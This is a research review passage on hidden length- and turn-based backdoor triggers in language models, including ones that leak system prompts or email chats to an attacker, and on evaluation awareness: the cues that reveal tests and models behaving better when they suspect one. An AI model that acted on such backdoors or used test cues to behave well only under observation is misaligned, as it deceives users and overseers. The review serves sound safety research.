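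Chat models also get information about position from the fact that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a token spread its attention evenly, each weight would be 1/50 at position 50 and 1/100 at position 100. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced signs of absolute position in three model families partly to this effect and partly to information that builds up in the models' internal vectors, some of it from the first token. The signs were strongest in the first few tokens and faint after about 25. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that even models with no position encoding learn roughly where each token is.

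### A backdoor that depends on the number of tokens

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) showed that an attacker who contributes a small part of a model's fine-tuning data can make input length a trigger. The attacker writes or collects natural texts that already have the right length and gives them false labels. A reviewer would find no filler or odd phrases in the texts, though the labels are still wrong.

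They fine-tuned four open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo 3 7B) to sort news stories by topic, using 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. The poisoning was meant to make the models label every story of the trigger length as "World". The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and type of trigger, and 100% for every type of trigger on Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because an unpoisoned Gemma already chose "World" 25% of the time. Poisoning with an exact length as the trigger lowered Gemma's accuracy on stories without the trigger only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

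The attack also worked on Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. With 90 poisoned examples, the success rate still averaged 91.4%.

Real training data will contain some honest examples that happen to have the trigger length. Wen and colleagues added such examples on purpose to see how much they weakened the backdoor:

| Trigger | Activates when the length is | Success with 20 honest examples | Success with 100 honest examples |
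|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | one particular number | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| Band | between two numbers | 98.1% | 86.7% |
| Threshold | at or above a number | 98.0% | 94.9% |

Contrary examples weaken an exact-length trigger most, but few ordinary texts will have exactly that length. A threshold covers many more lengths, so a large ordinary dataset could contain far more than 100 contrary examples, a case the table doesn't cover.

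The models learned the length thresholds only approximately. In another experiment, the backdoor was meant to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 35% at 61, and didn't reach 100% until 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the position encoding, which gives neighbouring positions similar rotations. Adding more examples of normal behaviour just below the threshold reduced the early activations, but also made the backdoor slightly less reliable above it.

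The system-prompt backdoor also worked on prompts that were not in the poisoned data, including random strings of characters. The model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given.

### Which signal activates it

A long input has higher position numbers than a short one, larger distances between tokens and more tokens overall. To separate these differences, Wen and colleagues gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a Gemma model with a threshold of 90 tokens, and changed only the position numbers.

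| Position numbers | Labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| Normal | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 | 24.2% |
| All raised by 80 | 24.2% |
| Multiplied by 2 | 81.7% |
| Multiplied by 3 | 100% |

The derivation predicts the result for the raised numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every position does not change the distances between positions, so the model's behavior should not change, whether or not it has a backdoor. The test is therefore more a check of the encoding than of the attack.

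Multiplying the positions is more informative because it increases the distances between tokens without adding tokens. The largest distance in a 90-token text is 89. Doubling the positions produces larger distances than that in texts of 46 tokens or more, and tripling them does so in texts of 31 or more. If the backdoor responds to large distances, tripling should activate it for nearly all the texts and doubling for only some, which roughly matches the results. The number of tokens stayed the same, so it cannot explain the increase in activations.

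But stretching also moves neighbouring words apart, which could confuse any model. Wen and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned model labels the stretched texts, which would show how much of the increase comes from confusion.

Padding consists of dummy tokens that software adds so that it can process texts of different lengths together. The software normally also sends the model an attention mask, a list that marks which tokens to ignore. Adding 50 masked tokens before or after a 50-token text left the rate of "World" labels at 26.7%, while a real article of 100 tokens activated the backdoor every time. Masked tokens therefore don't count toward the length that triggers the backdoor.

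Clean models also represent length. Wen and colleagues trained probes on each layer to tell texts of at least 90 tokens from texts of at most 65, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a clean model, the score fell to 0.90 by layer 34 as the model shifted toward representing the story's topic. In the poisoned model, it stayed at 1.0 throughout. The attacker therefore only had to train the model to keep the length information and act on it.

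### A conversation that grows into the trigger

Chat software usually resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so the input gets longer each time. A trigger based on a length threshold can therefore activate even if the attacker does nothing and the user types nothing unusual.

Wen and colleagues trained a model to behave normally in short conversations but, in long ones, to issue a command that emails the conversation to the attacker. Below 500 tokens, it issued the command in 1% of 100 trials. It issued the command and included the right text in 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and in 75% of 32 trials above 700 tokens. They counted the text as right if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, so the rest may contain errors. The attack works only if software carries out such commands without asking the user.

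Wen and colleagues define length over the whole formatted input, so the system prompt counts toward the trigger threshold. If a product's system prompt alone exceeded the threshold, the product would misbehave from the first message, and its developer would probably notice. An attacker who doesn't know how the product will use the model has to guess a suitable threshold.

Counting turns instead of tokens avoids this problem. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss, and the model starts giving a fixed reply at its ninth turn. Across four models, the reply appeared 98.1% of the time on the intended turns and almost never earlier. On one model, Lu and colleagues varied conversation length separately. The backdoor worked about equally well at the ninth turn whether the input averaged 1,842 tokens or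 3,885, and an eighth turn with 3,842 tokens hardly ever activated it, so the model was evidently responding to the turn rather than the length.

### Cleaning, truncation, padding and templates

Unicode normalization and character filters do little against length and position triggers because the text contains no suspicious characters to remove. Rewording a long message usually leaves it long. Cleaning may happen to shorten a text below a trigger's length threshold, but it could just as easily bring a text to the exact length, or into the range of lengths, that activates a trigger.

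Truncation, which cuts off everything beyond a limit, can do much more. Wen and colleagues did not test it, but we can infer its effect on a trigger with a threshold of 90 tokens. A limit of 60 tokens keeps every input below the threshold, while a limit of 200 lets the trigger survive. A chat product that drops old messages to stay under a limit has the same effect. The drawback is that the model cannot use the removed text.

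Truncating the training data as well could backfire. Poisoned texts of 90 tokens or more would all become 60 tokens long, and the model might learn that length as the trigger. Every long input would then activate the backdoor, because it would be truncated to the same length. Clean long texts in the training data would weaken this association.

Padding is harmless only while the mask works. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, point out that in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library, leaving out the mask makes the model treat padding as real input. They simulated this mistake in ten models, adding up to 128 padding tokens. The models' internal vectors shifted, some older and smaller models wrote much worse answers, and a large amount of padding weakened one model's refusals. In a model with a length backdoor, unmasked padding could also take a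 short message past the threshold, depending on which other messages the software processed with it.

The tokenizer determines how many tokens a text contains, so an attacker preparing poisoned data has to estimate lengths for the victim's tokenizer and prompt format. Wen and colleagues consider a length threshold the most realistic trigger when these are uncertain, because an error of a few tokens matters little, whereas an exact-length trigger requires precise knowledge. Splitting a 50-token message into single characters would probably take it past 90 tokens without changing a letter. Text in languages that need more tokens per sentence would reach a threshold sooner.

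A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around messages to show who is speaking. It affects a length trigger only by adding some tokens to each message, but a turn trigger depends on it because the model uses the markers to identify the turn. Lu and colleagues replaced the template's speaker names with generic ones, and the backdoor still worked 86% to almost 100% of the time. Switching entirely to an unfamiliar format cut this to below 5%, but it also nearly halved the models' scores on a general knowledge test, including a clean model's.

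### Defences against length triggers

Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences, including ONION, which deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability, on the assumption that a trigger will look out of place. At its most aggressive setting, ONION shortened texts from 100 tokens to 89.9 on average. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 90.5%, and this drop came from the shortening. Lu and colleagues found that ONION was equally ineffective against their turn trigger, as was translating messages into another language and back.

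BAIT searches for outputs that a model is suspiciously likely to produce. It flagged none of the models with a threshold trigger.

STRIP mixes an input with unrelated texts and checks whether the model's answer changes, as a clean model's should. A model with an active backdoor keeps giving the same answer. Each added text was about 60 tokens long, so STRIP often pushed inputs over the 90-token trigger threshold. With inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy of the answer's first word, which measures how much it varied, was 0.01 in the poisoned model and 0.79 in a clean one. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropies were similar, at 1.04 in the poisoned model and 0.98 in the clean one. STRIP could also miss a trigger that requires an exact length or a range of lengths, because the added text can make the input too long.

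Further training only partly removes these backdoors. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their model that reveals its system prompt, using news stories as training data. It then classified news as accurately as a clean model, but the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. After fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues' turn trigger still worked more than 95% of the time on three models and 70.6% of the time on the fourth.

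Wen and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to send a model similar requests at many different lengths and look for sudden changes in behaviour. The blurred limits should help, since a tester who misses an exact trigger by a token may still see it activate sometimes. Long conversations cost more to test, however, and an attacker can set the threshold beyond the length that testers usually reach. (Prompt length can also be an evaluation cue.)

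The attacker can require a particular word as well as a minimum length. Wen and colleagues built such a backdoor with the letters "cf" at the start of the input. At first the model often responded to the letters and ignored the length, but extra examples with correct outputs near the threshold fixed this. Neither varying the length alone nor trying the letters in short prompts would expose this backdoor.

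## How language models tell test prompts from real use

Prompt length is one of many differences between tests and real conversations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that the median length was 248 characters for questions from standard benchmarks and 113 for people's first messages to a chatbot.

When asked, current models can tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. But they seldom raise the subject themselves, and recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what they do. Small models rely heavily on a prompt's layout, which software can standardize. Larger models also seem to use the situation the prompt describes, and changing that would change the test.

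### Recognizing a test when asked

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output or whether an evaluator would score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

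The study reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested each did better than their predecessors. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the best current models can probably do better than 0.89.

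The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motivation behind coding tasks from SWE-bench and professional tasks from GDPval was to measure a model. But when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always said they came from a test. Both answers are reasonable, since these benchmarks consist of realistic work. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model. Using one fixed set for all models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

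The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in a transcript, which explained 11.25% of the variation in scores among real transcripts. Every model rated coding sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. A benchmark that takes its real transcripts from one model and its tests from another may partly measure how well models recognize a writing style.

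Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from what any company's users send.

### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built linear probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Each probe was the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt. They then tested whether the probes could separate real users' prompts from those of MASK, a test of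 honesty. At the best layer of every model, the AUROC was above 0.7, but at several layers the probes did worse than guessing, especially in the Olmo models.

The same models rarely mentioned being tested. Each answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated the replies for signs that the model thought it was in a test. In every model, at least 93.9% of replies showed none. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were barely more likely to produce such a remark. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it never exceeded the best result from a random direction.

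The weak correlation is not very surprising, because all 1,000 prompts were tests and so few replies contained a remark. Heidari and colleagues also pushed the internal vectors of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, which raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model mentions, even though it poorly predicts when the model will mention it.

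When Anthropic tests new models, it checks both their output and their internal vectors for signs that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for single turns in simulated conversations. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal vectors suggested that it suspected a test, but its output didn't mention one. In 0.8%, it mentioned a test without clear internal signs, and 0.3% had both a mention and clear internal signs. Reading only the output would have missed most of the suspected cases. But the internal method found clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentioned a test, so it probably misses many cases too.

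Evaluation awareness seems to be rising. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company counted the test transcripts in which internal evidence linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these made up 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

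According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organization Apollo Research found more stated awareness of being tested in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving.

Training a model on data without remarks about being tested may not stop it from making them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which researchers removed, at an early stage, every transcript that mentioned a test. The model still made such remarks more often during later training.

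### Acting differently in a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on a test cue in English and five Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each preceded by one of several notes in the same language. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate compared with no note, averaged over all models and languages.

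| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs replies to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| The company logs replies and its AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks the conversation as a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The conversation is a formal, scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plainest note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, so that the models refused them about as often in the Indian languages as in English. If models recognize a test, its results could therefore hide the weaker protection that speakers of those languages normally get. The note also raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

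These results show that models respond when told about a test, which is easier than detecting one unaided. The models may also have read the notes as a request to be careful, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. In that study, 35 open models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests than in real use, the two remarks should have had opposite effects.

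Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, including how well a model recognized tests and how much a change of framing affected its compliance with harmful requests. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. It showed that models better at recognizing tests changed their behaviour less when the framing changed (rank correlation −0.79). This held after the researchers controlled for model size. A high detection score is therefore no evidence that a model behaves differently in tests, at least among open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

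The newest models may respond more strongly to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming honeypot where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2 would look several times more honest in a test it recognizes than it is when it doesn't suspect one.

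### Layout and purpose

Benchmark questions often have lettered answer options and follow a fixed template, while people write to chatbots more freely. A probe trained to separate the two kinds of prompt may therefore learn to recognize layout. Devbunova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of prompts that vary layout and purpose separately. The first two were ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, matched for length. For the third, a language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions. The fourth consisted of opening lines, which have no benchmark layout, from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

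Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four sets together, so that layout no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Purpose | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
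| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize only layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on its output. Studies that trained probes this way and reported evaluation awareness may therefore have measured how well a model represents multiple-choice questions.

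The second probe looks much better, but it may not have learned to detect a prompt's purpose either. All the real prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of user chats, and the tests came from other collections. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets, so it could have succeeded by recognizing the subjects that people bring to chatbots. The probe also labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a harmful request from a benchmark may look like one from a real user, but the probe evidently doesn't recognize tests in general. Trying it on real and test prompts from new sources would be more informative.

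The same objection applies less strongly to Heidari and colleagues, who built their probe from pairs that differ only in who the model is supposedly talking to. But they tested it on user chats and MASK prompts, which differ in layout and subject as well as purpose.

Layout also affects how models answer when asked directly whether a prompt is a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 32 models Devbunova's four sets of prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary chat transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Devbunova's second probe could separate the same prompts almost perfectly using that model's internal vectors, so the vectors contain a difference that the model's answers don't reflect.

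### Larger models and other cues

Larger models seem to rely less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts came from tests, and had another model sort the six models' reasons. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the task or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, the share was about 60%, and another 35% or so concerned the apparent purpose of the prompt or a memory of the benchmark it came from.

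A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two models of one family. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium, which is consistent with the larger model using more of the prompt. However, the category of artificial-looking details includes content, such as mock websites and invented names, as well as layout. The headline figures may therefore overstate the shift from format to context, and the study provides no direct evidence about models the size of Claude or GPT.

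Writing style can also signal to a model that a prompt is a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) paired programming questions with paragraphs that GPT-5 wrote in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. With the researcher style, which had longer sentences, technical terms and citations, the share of prompts that models identified as tests rose by 13 to 27 percentage points. The models still answered "test" 15% to 55% of the time when the system prompt described the setting as real use.

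This can be reconciled with Devbunova's finding that an academic tone made no difference. Devbunova's probe was trained on prompts that could be classified by layout alone, so nothing in its training required it to use subtler cues. Baek and colleagues asked the models themselves, which can use any cue they have learned. Citations and technical detail also involve more than tone.

### What standardizing prompts can remove

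A developer can remove many of these cues by passing test prompts and live prompts through the same software. The software can give both the same system prompt and chat template, strip out unusual spacing and bullet points, and convert all text to one case. Prompts that differ only in these features become identical. Text is easier to standardize than recordings and images, which carry traces of the microphone or camera.

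Each step has a drawback. Taking the lettered options out of a multiple-choice question, for example, makes the answer harder to score automatically. The software also has to process test prompts and real prompts in the same way, because if a developer lower-cases only the tests, lower case becomes a new evaluation cue.

Singh and Chaudhary used a language model to reword 200 prompts that models had confidently identified as tests, replacing phrases that pointed to a test with phrases typical of real use. This changed the verdict in 39.0% of cases on Llama-3 8B and up to 59.5% on Phi-3 Mini. When they also pushed the models' internal vectors away from the "test" direction, the verdict changed in 63% to 78% of cases. These figures reflect the addition of misleading cues as well as the removal of test cues.

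Rewording a prompt can change a model's verdict while leaving the cue in its internal vectors. Nayan and colleagues reworded the questions in a dataset about whether a model is under its developer's oversight, and the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2-9B, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A linear probe trained on the model's internal vectors for the original questions still separated the reworded ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

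Some cues survive any rewording that preserves the meaning. Suppose a prompt tells an office assistant that the company will replace it at five o'clock, and that same afternoon the assistant finds an email that would let it blackmail the only manager who could stop the replacement. A developer can put the prompt in lower case, add typing errors and turn the bullet points into a rambling paragraph, but the coincidence has to remain because the test is about what the assistant does with the email.

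The data-processing inequality from the first section makes this precise. Write g for the rewording and m for a fact about the prompt's meaning, such as whether it contains a convenient coincidence. If g preserves the meaning, anyone who can work out m from the original can also work it out from the reworded prompt. Working out m is itself a way of processing the reworded prompt, so the total variation distances between tests and real use satisfy

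distance for m ≤ distance for reworded prompts ≤ distance for original prompts.

Suppose 40% of test prompts and 2% of live prompts contain such a coincidence. The distance for m is then 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. With equal numbers of test and live prompts, the best guesser is right at least ½(1 + 0.38) = 69% of the time, no matter how thorough the rewording is.

Other cues fall between layout and meaning. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes instructions for rating the realism of test scenarios, which list giveaways such as the phone number (555) 555-5555, a chief executive called John Smith, and a firm called "Tech Company". Lower-casing and reformatting leave these in place. A developer can replace them with believable details without affecting the test, but someone has to notice them first. The instructions also mention overly convenient coincidences, which are much harder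 to replace.

### Several weak cues together

Removing some of the cues may achieve little if others remain. Suppose a guesser looks for five cues: a capital first letter, lettered answer options, formal language, an invented company name and a convenient coincidence. Each cue on its own gives the right answer for 75% of tests and 75% of live prompts, and the cues are independent within each group. The guesser goes with the majority, which is right if at least three of the five cues are right:

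10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 ≈ 0.90.

The developer then standardizes case and layout, which removes the first two cues. The majority of the remaining three is right with probability

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 0.422 + 0.422 ≈ 0.84.

Removing two of the five cues lowers the guesser's accuracy only from 90% to 84%. With a single cue left, it would still be 75%.

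Real cues are rarely independent. People who write lettered options probably also use capital letters, so the second cue adds less than the calculation assumes. In the extreme case where all five cues always agree, the five together are right 75% of the time, and removing two does not change that. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis of about 32,000 replies from six models, offers some evidence that the effects of small cues add together. None of the phrases the researcher inserted had a significant effect on refusals by itself after correction for multiple comparisons, but their combined effect was consistent with the sum of their individual effects.

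Removing cues helps more when tests are rare. Suppose only one prompt in a hundred is a test. Each cue that points to a test triples the odds that the prompt is one, because it appears in 75% of tests and 25% of live prompts. If all five cues point to a test, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. With two cues removed, the remaining three can raise the odds only to 27:99, or 21%.

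With five cues, a guesser who answers "test" only when a test is more likely than not would catch 24% of tests and wrongly flag about 0.1% of live prompts. With three, the guesser would never answer "test". Three cues would still be enough to change the behavior of a model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain of being in real use, because they can indicate a 21% chance of a test.

### Making the situation more realistic

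Rewording can't make an implausible situation plausible, so some researchers try to write more plausible situations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), whose authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, describes two methods for tests in which one model simulates the user and environment of the model being tested. In the first, the simulating model drafts several versions of its next step, a copy of the tested model criticizes their realism, and the test continues with the most realistic revision. The second runs the tested model inside the kind of software that real coding agents use. Combining the methods improved realism more than either did alone.

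The first method depends on the tested model honestly reporting what gives a test away. A model could preserve its ability to recognize tests by criticizing minor flaws and leaving out the clue it relied on most.

Another approach is to start from a real session and let the test continue it, so that only the later part is artificial. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks these tests by having a judge model compare a test transcript with a real session and pick the more realistic one. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't pick out the tests by looking for misbehaviour. The researchers mainly want to know whether the continuation makes a session look less real. They also scan for remarks about being in a test, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

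The UK AI Security Institute argues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that a model's suspicion doesn't always spoil a test. If people bring the same tasks to the model in real use, a task that makes it suspicious in a test will also make it suspicious there, so the test is still a fair guide to how the model behaves in real use. Suspicion caused by the test's surroundings, such as unconvincing simulated tools, is a bigger problem because it arises only in tests. To separate the two, the institute collected real coding sessions from its staff and had a language model summarize each one as a task.

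The argument holds only if tests and real use contain the same tasks. Honeypots usually don't meet this condition, because their designers choose situations that would be dangerous in real use but rarely occur there.

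## Whether recordings and images give a test away

A spoken test can differ from real use even when its wording is realistic, because researchers often have a speech synthesizer read the questions. Test images can also differ from people's own photographs in size and compression.

Models could use these differences to recognize a test, but nobody seems to have shown that any model does. The closest evidence comes from speech recognizers that react to the sound of a particular benchmark and from detectors of fake speech and images that learned how researchers had prepared the files.

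### Why many voice tests use synthetic speech

*MULTIVOX* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025) compares its voice-assistant benchmark with seven earlier ones. Three use human speech, two use synthetic speech and two use both. Four of the seven imitate a conversation with an assistant, and just one of those uses human speech alone.

Newer benchmarks also use synthetic speech. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,980 spoken science questions for *S³-Bench* with a synthesizer that imitated voices from a public collection of recordings. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026) uses synthetic clips to test whether assistants remember how a user sounded, and *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) uses them to test whether assistants respond to a distressed or sarcastic tone.

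Researchers convert written tests into speech mainly to cut costs and keep comparisons controlled. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) made spoken versions of two written tests of whether models call the right software tools. They could reuse the original answers and scoring rules, and compare each spoken task with its written version. On one test, models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower on the spoken version.

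Laskar and colleagues call synthetic speech an "optimistic deployment proxy" because they expect spontaneous speech to be harder for models. Synthetic speech may also be easy to recognize. They used four stock voices and mixed in recorded noise from places such as cars and cafés. People usually raise their voices in a noisy café, but a synthesizer doesn't make that adjustment unless it is configured to.

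Synthetic clips can pass researchers' checks and still sound synthetic. Three people reviewed every clip in *VoiceLongMemEval*, and Liu and colleagues transcribed their clips automatically and inspected any whose transcript was wrong. For *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, five listeners judged whether the clips conveyed the intended emotion, accent and age.

Selvakumar and colleagues used professional actors for nearly all their own recordings. To see whether this was worthwhile, they took 100 samples that depended on tone of voice and had ten people rate the actors' recordings and two synthesizers' versions. The raters judged how well each version conveyed the intended quality, such as an emotion, and how natural it sounded.

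| Voice | Intended quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| ElevenLabs | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| CosyVoice | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Expressive speech is hard to synthesize, so the gap is probably smaller for plain questions, and newer synthesizers may have narrowed it further. Tests recorded by actors don't sound like real use either, because the actors perform a script. For MultiVox, an audio engineer also added the background sounds afterwards.

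### How well audio models detect synthetic speech

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice software company, asked 15 audio language models to rate how human a voice sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 41 human and 160 synthetic clips, which lasted from about half a minute to more than three minutes. Most models rated both kinds highly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview separated them best, with Kimi-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro closest behind.

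The main measure is the gap between a model's average ratings for human and synthetic clips. Ayllon and colleagues also report accuracy, counting ratings above 3 as "human" and below 3 as "synthetic". Accuracy is hard to interpret because most of the clips are synthetic. A model that gave every clip the same label would be right about 80% of the time (160 of 201 clips) if that label were "synthetic" and 20% if it were "human".

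A model's ratings may not reflect everything in its internal vectors. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier detectors built on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. One that used wav2vec 2.0 had an equal error rate of 0.82% on a standard test, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector flags human speech at the same rate as it misses synthetic speech.

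Detectors often fail on unfamiliar synthesizers. Singh and colleagues, whose company sells a detector, made 12,000 clips with three recent synthesizers and found that a detector that worked on one could fail on another. They also cite detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard dataset but no better than guessing on recordings from elsewhere. This weakness matters less for recognizing tests, because a model would only need to recognize the few synthesizers that benchmark makers use, and public benchmarks may well be in its training data.

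How much synthetic speech gives away depends on how common it is in tests and in real use. Suppose it makes up a share s of test recordings and r of live ones, and a model flags a share h of synthetic clips and f of human clips. The model then flags sh + (1 − s)f of test recordings and rh + (1 − r)f of live ones, and the difference is

(s − r)(h − f).

As an invented example, suppose 70% of test recordings are synthetic, as are 2% of live ones, because some people who can't speak use synthesizers. If the model flags 80% of synthetic clips and 10% of human ones, it flags 59% of test recordings and 11.4% of live ones, a difference of 0.476. With equal numbers of test and live recordings, it could classify about ½(1 + 0.476) = 74% of them correctly from this cue alone.

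### Speech recognizers that react to a benchmark's sound

Ayllon and colleagues also tested 11 speech recognizers from a public leaderboard for signs that their developers had tuned them to its benchmarks. In one benchmark, VoxPopuli, the official transcripts sometimes differ from what the speaker said, and recognizers often reproduced these errors.

In another check, the researchers silenced names and numbers to see whether a recognizer would still write the missing words. They also looked at words with two spellings that sound the same, such as "color" and "colour". Some recognizers followed the spelling convention of the benchmark each clip came from. Most of the 11 recognizers failed at least one of the checks, though they did not all fail the same one.

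For the last check, the researchers took sentences for which recognizers had reproduced a wrong transcript, and synthesized the correct words in two voices, one generic and one like the original speaker's. The errors largely disappeared with the generic voice, so something about the original sound, perhaps the speaker's voice, had affected the transcripts.

Ayllon and colleagues' results, which they call preliminary, show that a model can change its output based on how a benchmark sounds, but memorization is enough to explain this. A recognizer can link familiar recordings to their published transcripts without representing that anyone is testing it, and that link wouldn't help it recognize a new test.

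### Fake-speech detectors that relied on silence

ASVspoof 2019 is a dataset for training detectors of fake speech. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the dataset's human recordings tended to have much longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones. Synthesizers usually produce little silence there because their developers trim it from the training recordings.

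They first trained a small network on a single number, the length of the opening silence, and its equal error rate was 15.1%. They then trained three larger detectors on whole recordings, on random 2.4-second slices, and on recordings without the silence at either end. A random slice only sometimes includes that silence. The table shows the equal error rates.

| Detector | Whole recordings | Random slices | Silence trimmed |
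|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
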